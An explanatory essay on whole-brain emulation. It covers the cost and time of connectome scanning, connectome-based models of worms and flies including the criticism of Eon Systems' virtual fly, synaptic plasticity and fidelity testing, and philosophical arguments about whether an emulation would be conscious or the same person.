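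The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project that took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software found 523 million synapses in the sample, but people have fully checked only a small fraction of its neurons. The sample is a cubic millimetre, about 57 times the volume of a whole fly brain, but it has slightly fewer neurons. Mammalian neurons are larger and more elaborate, so neuron counts understate the step from flies to mammals.

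Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty electron microscopes could scan a whole mouse brain in four years, assuming each has 91 beams and runs around the clock. This projection is sometimes presented as a completed scan. Current projects aim for about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 percent of the brain, although BRAIN CONNECTS, an American programme, intends to map all of it. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* says this "will take many years", and the Allen Institute, which leads one of the programme's centres, is still scaling up its methods.

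### What a whole human brain would take

#### Money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the inflation-adjusted cost of reconstructing a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. This is probably too low at today's prices, because zebrafish larvae have smaller neurons than humans do. Proofreading just the local part of one mouse cortical neuron's axon took about 40 hours, which would cost $400 at $10 an hour.

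Zanichelli and colleagues also project that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human connectome to roughly $100 billion. That would require another hundredfold reduction within a few years, whereas the previous 165-fold reduction took about four decades. AI proofreading makes a steep fall plausible, but it doesn't speed up the microscopes.

#### Time

LICONN images about 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one instrument running continuously would image roughly 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the instrument would need around 900,000 years to image it.

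Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already collect voxels about 56 times as fast. At that speed, the scan would take about 16,000 instrument-years, or 1,600 microscopes running for ten years. However, these microscopes currently image too coarsely for dense tracing, and nobody has shown that they can keep their speed on samples expanded as much as LICONN's. Extra rounds of staining and imaging to label more proteins would also add time.

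Electron microscopy starts from a better position but has less obvious room to speed up. Collins and colleagues calculate that a single microscope would need between 333,333 and 3.6 million years to scan a human brain, depending on the microscope model. The fastest model costs about $500,000. Finishing in ten years would take about 33,000 of them, at a cost of about $17 billion for the microscopes alone. That estimate relies on a projected scanning speed.

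#### Storage

Images of a human brain at 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The world's digital storage capacity in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Scanning at 25 nanometres would cut the total to between 128 and 180 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), but would leave only two voxels across the thinnest axons.

The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of an entire human brain impossible because of the amount of data. Its own human project uses light microscopy at lower resolution and aims to map most of the large axons. "Impossible" may be too strong if compression works at scale. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons noticeably harder to trace. At the 2023 disk price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues use, storing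 2.4 zettabytes would cost about $26 billion uncompressed and about $200 million with 128-fold compression. On these figures, building and running thousands of microscopes is a harder problem than storing the data.

### What the scan leaves out

Even with expansion microscopy, a scan would omit much of the chemistry that determines how a neuron behaves. Researchers have labelled about 20 proteins in the same tissue, a small share of the molecules involved in learning alone. Some signals also bypass synapses, so a list of synapses does not capture their effects. The worm's genes, for example, encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells not directly connected to the one that releases them.

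A scan is also a still image, so it cannot show how a synapse would have changed with further experience. Researchers have to record the brain's activity before death. The MICrONS team recorded 76,000 cells in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched video clips, then removed the tissue for mapping. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation. For nearly all of a person's neurons, modellers would have to infer the missing values from the scan or borrow them from other brains.

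## From a wiring diagram to a working model

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet turned it into a model that does everything the worm does. A working model also needs to include how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits, how quickly it acts, and how experience changes it.

### What the wiring leaves open

A synapse's effect depends on the chemical that one neuron releases and on the other neuron's receptors for it. Identifying one chemical may not be enough to predict the effect, because many neurons release more than one. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worm neuron called AFD. It has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also signals with neuropeptides. A model based on glutamate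 alone would get the sign of the connection wrong.

Another difficulty is that neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust whole groups of neurons, can strengthen some connections and weaken others. One wiring diagram therefore contains several possible circuits, and the animal's internal state determines which one operates.

Recordings of brain activity do not necessarily supply the missing values, because many different settings can produce the same activity. Take a neuron whose response r is the weighted sum of two inputs:

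r = w_A a + w_B b

Suppose a neuron's response is r = w_A a + w_B b, where a and b are the firing rates of neurons A and B, and the weights w_A and w_B are the strengths of their connections to it. If A and B always fire together at the same rate, then r = (w_A + w_B)a. Weights of 3 and −1 then fit the recordings as well as weights of 1 and 1, although B inhibits the neuron in the first case and excites it in the second. Stimulating A alone would distinguish the two cases, which longer recordings can't do, because the response would be three times as large in the first case as in the second.

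A real neuron may have thousands of inputs whose activity partly overlaps. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, conclude that realistic models of spiking networks remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to stimulate neurons systematically and measure how other neurons respond. This would produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences every other neuron. The usual tool for stimulating the neurons is optogenetics, which gives them a gene that makes them respond to light.

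### The worm

Randi and colleagues made such a map for the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and carry a fluorescent marker that brightens when the neuron is active. They held 113 worms still and, every 30 seconds, aimed a pulse of light at a single neuron while filming the others. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6 percent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. (The criteria were strict, and many of the remaining pairs were inconclusive.)

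The team then compared the map with predictions based on the connectome. Their model sent signals along every path in the wiring diagram, with strengths taken from synapse counts and signs inferred from gene activity. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more, but across all pairs the fit was worse than if the model had predicted the average response every time. Randi and colleagues next let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best matched the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor. Better estimates of synaptic strength alone would therefore probably not make the model accurate.

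Signals that travel outside the synapses explain part of the mismatch between the wiring and the measured responses. The team repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and similar chemicals, and the responses in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should not have responded. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. Another 53 pairs of neurons appeared to communicate only through such chemicals, about as fast as other pairs did.

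Some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about timing and other properties. The engineered worms also moved at less than a fifth of normal speed when free. But the mismatch does not depend entirely on the model, since many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

BAAIWorm is a more ambitious attempt to build a working model of a worm from its wiring diagram. Lei Ma's team at Peking University published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It connects a model brain to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. The brain has 136 neurons, fewer than half the worm's total, with realistic shapes and ion channels. The team's paper, *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, describes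 the first version as "only structurally accurate", because its network activity was unrealistic. The team then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections. According to the *BAAIWorm* code page, they fitted the network to correlations in recorded activity and trained the link from neurons to muscles separately.

The finished model zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real worm does. This shows that some settings of the wiring can produce the behaviour, but not that the worm uses them. The model also cannot learn, because its synapses stay fixed while it runs.

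Better data would narrow the possibilities. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues that a whole-worm model needs several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals, and that the tools for this now work across the whole nervous system. Until now, modellers have usually had to combine wiring data from some worms with activity data from others.

### The fly

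#### Feeding and grooming

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model from the fly's wiring. It did better on two simple behaviours than the worm results had suggested it would. They modelled about 127,000 neurons with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, giving every neuron identical properties. Synapse counts set the relative strengths of the connections, and software predicted from the images which neurons excite and which inhibit. The only free parameter was the size of a single synapse's effect.

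When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The result therefore depended on the measured wiring and not only on the network's size.

The researchers also tested the model against real flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right for 95 percent of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right for 87 percent, because most types have no effect. Over all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91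 percent of the time, or 84 percent excluding these 106 tests.

Some of the model's successes were not obvious from the connections alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna both have many synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming, 103 from one group and 78 from the other. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that a set of taste neurons that researchers had associated with attraction to salt would discourage feeding.

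Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, whereas real neurons often fire at rest. Inhibiting a resting neuron therefore has no effect in the model, which made wrong predictions about a cell type that probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. It was also wrong about a type that seems to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses is extensive. The model's successes came from short pathways from a sense organ to a movement, which may be the easiest part of the brain to predict from wiring.

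#### Seeing motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used machine learning to fill in the missing values. Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all based on the measured wiring. This left 734 unknown values: two for each cell type (its resting voltage and how fast its voltage decays) and one for each connected pair of types (the strength of a single synapse). The team trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

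They trained 50 such networks and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the ten networks' typical prediction was correct for all 32. The networks also identified the fly's known motion-detecting neurons. A network with the correct wiring but random values for the unknowns could still distinguish light-preferring cells from dark-preferring ones, but it predicted direction poorly. Even a trained network did badly if it had only a rough account of which cell types connect.

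Training produced networks that worked differently, though. The neuron T4c responds to upward motion in real flies, but in the 50 trained networks it sometimes preferred upward motion, sometimes downward motion, and sometimes neither. The average errors of these three groups on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. Networks with identical wiring and almost identical performance therefore differed internally, and average error was less than half a percent higher in the networks that reversed T4c's direction than in those that got it right.

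A single recording from T4c would rule out the wrong groups, and the right group also gives the correct behaviour for two of the neurons that feed into T4c. Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works best where connections are sparse, and they tested this on artificial networks whose true settings they knew. When each neuron connected to 10 percent of its possible partners, the median correlation between the copied and true activity was 0.85. At 80 percent, it fell to 0.38. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every density.

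This is encouraging, since real brains are sparsely connected. But the method also needs a task to train on. Motion detection and the circuit that performs it are both well understood, but for most of the human cortex, modellers would need to learn what the circuits do, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

A badly chosen comparison can also make biological wiring look more useful than it is. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) compared the fly vision network with randomly wired networks of the same size. After five training steps, the fly network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698. But both had started from settings tuned for the fly wiring. When both started from the same untuned settings, the difference almost vanished. Dhiman measured only the first ten steps of learning on a small task, so the result does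 not undermine the predictions about individual neurons.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, beside flickering dots that represent its brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to the announcement, which Human Progress reprinted in *The first multi behavior brain upload*, the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with "95% accuracy". This figure appears to come from the 106-type screen, which tested whether flies lifted one segment of the proboscis.

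The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. Eon combined the Shiu brain model, the Lappalainen vision model and NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and the activity of a few output neurons steers the body. The body's new position determines what the fly senses next.

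Eon's team built much of the link between these parts by hand, choosing how strongly a stimulus activates a sensory neuron and how much an output neuron affects, for example, turning speed. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the rest of the body, and Eon used only a handful. One controls forward speed, two control steering, and another type triggers grooming. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon calls the model's visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does, and acknowledges that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

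About 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord help turn the brain's commands into movement, and Eon's model contains none of them. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* reports that many clusters of neurons running between the brain and the nerve cord contain cells that control particular behaviours, including walking, feeding and grooming. The newsletter essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced by a short script telling the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

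Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach an artificial network to translate the worm model's motor activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right.

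The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the fly vision study, who says any random network attached to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, largely accepts the criticism. He told the magazine that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

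However, the worm-fly hybrid is not an exact parallel, because its builders trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it set its link by hand. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts. Eon has released no paper or code, so outsiders cannot check the details. Reviewers for *eLife* agreed with the hybrid paper's warning but wanted to see the same test with random or shuffled networks. One reviewer noted that a worm's wiring can generate rhythms, which may be enough for walking.

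The same control would settle much of the argument about Eon's fly. If the fly still groomed and fed at the right moments after someone shuffled its connections, the wiring would be contributing nothing. The shuffling test on the original brain model suggests that feeding, at least, would usually fail. The connectome may therefore help select behaviours, but the video provides no evidence that it does.

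### The rules by which synapses change

All these models keep their synapses fixed while they run, but synapses in a living brain change over several timescales. Within seconds, a synapse that has just been very active may weaken as it runs short of transmitter, or strengthen as calcium builds up inside it. Over minutes to hours, repeated activity can strengthen a synapse for longer (long-term potentiation) or weaken it for longer (long-term depression). Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones, so the connectome itself goes out of date.

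Modellers do have equations for some of this. A common one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength w according to the delay Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and a spike in the receiving one:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if the receiver fires first (Δt < 0)

If the sender fires just before the receiver, it probably helped cause the receiver's spike, and the synapse strengthens. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, while τ₊ and τ₋, typically a few tens of milliseconds, determine how quickly the effect fades as the time between the spikes increases.

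Experimenters have measured such curves by making pairs of neurons fire in set patterns, often in slices of tissue. It is much less clear whether the same curves hold for the irregular activity of a working brain. The outcome also varies with the type of synapse, its position on the dendrite, how fast the neurons fire, and whether a neuromodulator such as dopamine is present. To build an emulation, researchers would need to know how each kind of synapse, in a given state, responds to any plausible pattern of activity over hours or days.

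Nobody has a good way to collect those data. Mapping every synapse requires dead tissue, so researchers cannot map the same brain again after its synapses change. They can follow some synapses in living animals for weeks, but only a tiny sample, and seeing a synapse grow does not reveal all the signals that caused the growth. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly but live in artificial conditions.

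Errors in these rules also accumulate. If a model makes certain synapses an extra 1 percent stronger every hour, compounded, they will be 27 percent too strong after a day and more than five times their correct strength after a week. Stronger synapses cause more firing, which can strengthen them further. Real brains have slower processes that keep activity within a normal range, and an emulation would have to copy those as well. Freezing the synapses avoids the problem, which is one reason so many modellers do it.

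Drugs and sleep loss give some idea of how accurate the rules would have to be. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can prevent people from forming new memories while leaving old ones intact. A night without sleep makes it harder to retain what someone learned the day before. Common antidepressants change how people respond to emotional events, sometimes over weeks. Some researchers have linked a small genetic difference in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in thinking style, though the evidence is mixed. By contrast, some people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak.

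A copy with slightly wrong rules might therefore start out much like the original but gradually learn, feel and react differently, as a person might on long-term medication. The comparison is imperfect because these drugs also affect signalling directly, which is hard to separate from their effects on plasticity. Still, the drugs' effects suggest that small chemical errors are more dangerous to memory and personality than to the ability to hold a conversation.

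### What a frozen copy could do

A copy of a person that was accurate in every respect except that its synapses never changed might seem normal for the first minute. It could recognise a friend, understand a question and answer it from memories already stored in its synapses. It could probably do some mental arithmetic, because people hold numbers in mind partly through continuing neural activity. Brief synaptic changes may also contribute to this kind of memory, so a copy that kept those and froze only the slower ones would do better.

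By the end of a day, a frozen copy would not remember that morning's conversation, and it would forget a new colleague's name as soon as its attention moved elsewhere. People with severe amnesia have similar trouble, but many can still form new habits and learn physical skills, which the copy could not do. Its operators could give it written notes, which would help with facts but not much with learning to play the violin or getting over a fear.

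Without the slow processes that stabilise a brain, the copy's activity might also settle into patterns that no healthy brain would produce. Nobody has run such a copy, so nobody knows whether it would stay coherent for minutes or hours.

### Testing whether an emulation is faithful

Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to evaluate emulations. The simplest test is to fit a model to part of a recording and see how well it predicts the rest, and researchers have begun to build such benchmarks. But a trained AI that does not resemble a brain could also do well on them. An emulation also should not have to match a recording perfectly, because animals do not repeat themselves exactly. In the 2023 atlas, worm neurons responded to some stimulations and not others, and one neuron's effect on another could even switch between excitation and inhibition. A fair test would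 therefore use Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard and allow errors within the brain's own noise.

Tests that use interventions are harder to pass by imitation. Experimenters can silence or stimulate the same neuron in the model and in the animal, then compare the effects on all the others, using interventions that were not used to fit the model. The worm atlas makes this possible on a large scale. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a recent model of the neurons that control the worm's movement. The model's builders stimulated these neurons one by one in simulation and compared the results with the atlas measurements. Repeating such tests with shuffled wiring would show how much of any success comes from the connectome.

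An emulation should also behave properly in situations its builders did not anticipate, and for the right internal reasons. In a fly's brain, for example, a ring of neurons tracks which way the fly is facing, and a spot of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model showed this pattern. This would be a good test because a model could produce a convincing video without reproducing the pattern.

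Testing plasticity takes longer. Researchers could give an emulation and a group of living animals the same lessons, then compare how quickly they learn and how much they remember days later. To test whether an emulation preserves an individual's memories, they could teach one animal something unusual before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers it. The first test can't be run on any of the worm and fly models described here, because their synapses do not change.

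Most of these tests would be impossible on a human. Surgeons cannot stimulate a person's neurons one by one, and the scan destroys the original, so nobody could compare it with the copy afterwards. Friends could question the copy, but a good imitation might also satisfy them. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then applying the findings to mammals. The findings may not transfer completely. For instance, Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may work especially well as fast signals in the worm because they have so little distance to travel. A mouse would be a natural intermediate test, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

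## Whether an emulation would think, feel or be the same person

Suppose an emulation of a woman's brain passed every test of fidelity its builders could devise. It did her job, told her jokes and expressed worry about her children. People could still disagree about whether it was intelligent, whether it was conscious, and whether it was her. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's sense, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. An emulation might solve hard problems without feeling anything, or it might have feelings and still be a different person from the woman who was scanned.

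Intelligence is the easiest of these to settle, because it concerns what a system can do. An emulation that behaves as a capable person would is intelligent, provided someone can make it faithful enough to behave that way. In *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental reason why a sufficiently detailed simulation could not behave indistinguishably from the original brain. This assumes that a computer can calculate whatever matters in brain activity, at least to within the brain's own noise. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human thought goes beyond computation. If he is right, emulations will visibly fail at some things that people can do.

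### The argument from computation

The usual argument that an emulation would have a mind, and not merely act as if it had one, has three premises:

1. What matters for having a mind is the computation that the brain carries out.
2. Hardware other than neurons can carry out the same computation.
3. The emulation carries out that computation.

The first premise is a form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing, distress and a wish to make it stop. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant activity is computation. The second premise is usually called substrate independence.

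*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), by the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, provided the organisation is described in enough detail to fix how they would behave. A system's functional organisation consists of a number of parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which the current states of all the parts and outside inputs determine each part's next state and the system's outputs. It does not depend on what the parts are made of.

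This comes very close to the strict definition of emulation, in which the model follows the brain's own rule of change once its states have new labels. If Chalmers is right, a strict emulation of a conscious brain is conscious. (One need not be a materialist to agree. Chalmers himself thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, but that it reliably accompanies the right organisation.)

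### Searle's room and storm

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with a stack of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back based only on their shapes. With good enough rules, his replies would be as good as a native speaker's. He would be running a program without understanding any Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

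Many critics reply that Searle is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Critics can respond that his head would then contain a second mind whose thoughts he could not access, an idea Searle finds absurd.

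Searle also considered a program that reproduces the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker, which is in effect a whole-brain emulation. He imagined a man carrying out the program by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered the brain a machine, and he allowed that a different chemistry might also produce a mind. But he denied that running the right program would be enough to produce one regardless of the hardware.

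The pipes seem mindless partly because it is hard to picture them working. A man performing one operation a second would need about 440 billion years, over thirty times the age of the universe, to simulate one second of the five-compartment brain model described earlier. Intuitions about a man in a room may be a poor guide to a process on that scale. Chalmers makes a similar point about the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment, in which the population of China plays the part of the neurons. He argues that it seems bizarre for such a crowd to have experiences, but just as bizarre that 100 billion cells do. These points weaken Searle's argument, but they don't show that the pipes would understand anything.

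In another well-known comparison, Searle points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But a simulated calculator does add, as a commenter on the essay *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* notes. Chalmers explains the difference in *Mind Uploading* (2014) by arguing that some properties, such as being a computer, depend only on a system's organisation, while others, such as being wet, do not. The storm comparison works only if consciousness, like wetness, depends on more than organisation, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

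### Whether the hardware matters

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a reason to think that simulating a brain would not produce consciousness, just as simulating rain makes nothing wet. The theory identifies consciousness with how much a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately, as measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). The program matters only through the physical causes and effects in the machine. In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly influences only a few others, and the circuits are the same whether they run an emulation or payroll software. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have therefore argued that a digital emulation would have almost no consciousness, even if it behaved exactly like a person. On their theory, a silicon machine could be conscious if its physical components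 interacted as neurons do.

Nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain, which makes the theory hard to test. The theory also implies that a big enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing useful, could be more conscious than a human. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats this as a refutation, while Tononi accepts the conclusion.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, raises a different objection in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), where he defends the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Engineers keep a computer's program separate from its hardware, so that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth finds no such separation in the brain. Some spikes, for instance, appear to protect the neuron from harmful by-products of its metabolism as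 well as carrying signals. Nitric oxide carries signals by diffusing straight through cell membranes, and the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that artificial neurons would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in an unmanageable number of places.

Seth also draws on "mortal computation", which saves energy by exploiting the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and so cannot be moved to another. If brains compute this way, the second premise may be false. An emulation could still approximate those peculiarities, but Seth points out that the approximation would be a different computation and might not be exact.

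Many of these facts show that a brain is hard to copy, but they don't show that a good copy would feel nothing. If a maintenance spike affects other neurons as any other spike does, the model can include the spike and leave out the metabolism. If metabolism changes the timing of later spikes, the model can include a variable for it. Level 6 of the 2008 roadmap already tracks chemical concentrations. To show that even a behaviourally perfect copy would lack consciousness, Seth needs the further claim that being alive is part of what makes a system conscious. He does not claim to have proved this or to have refuted computational functionalism. In a commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth emphasises may not be unique to living things. If so, some artificial systems might have them too, though a program on ordinary chips might not.

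### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In his main argument that an emulation would be conscious, Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of a living woman's brain would feel nothing. He then imagines surgeons replacing her neurons one at a time with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs, until no neurons are left. Her behaviour therefore never changes, and at every stage she says that she feels fine. By assumption, though, her consciousness has gone by the end, so it must have either vanished suddenly or faded.

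If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and swapping the cell back could restore it. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. If consciousness faded gradually, there would be people like Joe, who is watching a basketball game with half his neurons replaced. Joe praises the bright red uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks this is implausible too, because conscious beings usually judge their own experiences fairly well unless something impairs them. The remaining possibility is that consciousness survives the whole replacement.

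A related argument concerns what the experiences are like. Suppose surgeons install a silicon duplicate of part of someone's visual system alongside the original, with a switch between them. If the duplicate produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, the person's experience would change between red and blue with each flip of the switch. But the person would notice nothing, since the two circuits affect the rest of the brain identically. Chalmers considers this even less believable than the case of Joe.

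He offers these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. Block says that the replacement argument begs the question. If the material matters, then Joe's experience does change, and people can fail to notice changes in their experience. Joe's assurances are weak evidence, because the chips would make him say the same things whatever he felt. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that silicon parts could match living neurons exactly. If they could not, behaviour would change along with consciousness, and there would be no puzzle to explain. Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument* relies partly on the assumption that consciousness has vague boundaries. Some half-replaced brains might then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, which is different from having faint experiences that their owners mistake for vivid ones.

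Joe's chips also differ from an emulation. The thought experiment ends with one chip in place of each neuron. In an emulation, one chip would handle millions of neurons, each represented by a set of numbers that the chip fetches and updates. Chalmers thinks this difference doesn't affect whether the system is conscious, and his examples include moving the neurons' work to a remote computer linked to the brain by radio. A supporter of integrated information theory would say that the difference is decisive. One could therefore accept that a brain of artificial neurons would be conscious and still doubt that a program in a data centre would be.

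### Whether the wiring is enough

The third premise is that the emulation carries out the brain's computation, and whether it does depends on what the builders copy. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) questions whether a connectome would be enough. Besides neuromodulators, he points to hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, which influence aggression. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the connectome. Being calm is a psychological state, so a model with only the wiring would leave out part of the person's psychology.

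The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation must either accept that consciousness depends on biology, and that an emulation will therefore not be conscious, or hold that the parts that matter to the mind lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its chemistry. On the second view, they would need to scan and understand much more, and emulation would lose the advantage of requiring little knowledge of how the brain works.

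He claims only that the biological theory remains a serious option. One argument for it, from Block, relies on an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal afterwards indicates which row to report, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without the signal, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw more letters than they could report. If so, global workspace theory is wrong to hold that consciousness is simply the availability of information for reasoning and speech. But this is evidence against only one functionalist theory. Consciousness might instead depend on some organisation within the visual system, which a detailed emulation would also copy.

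The economist Robin Hanson replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that almost everyone who has discussed emulation expected it to require more than a map of the brain's wiring. He is right about most participants in the 2007 workshop. Mandelbaum's argument is still a good reason to reject forecasts that assume an emulation is nearly complete once the connectome is.

Mandelbaum adds that unfeeling emulations might be useless even as workers. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. On many theories, beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to produce action, so it might have no beliefs either. Hanson answers that an emulation, by definition, behaves as the original person would. Employers could train, pay and supervise it as usual, and they never know for certain whether their human staff have real motives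 either. A former student of Mandelbaum's objects in the comments that Hanson misses the point, because Mandelbaum expects a connectome-only copy to behave differently, perhaps as a sluggish version of an energetic person.

They seem to be talking about different machines. A copy that leaves out the chemistry of motivation and sits idle has clearly failed as an emulation. If a copy includes that chemistry and works as hard as the original, whether it really wants anything is a question about consciousness, which an employer can ignore.

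### Whether the copy would be the same person

Even a conscious copy with all of someone's memories might be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and therefore, on his view, the same kind of experiences. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to make two beings the same person, even if it may be enough to give them the same kind of consciousness.

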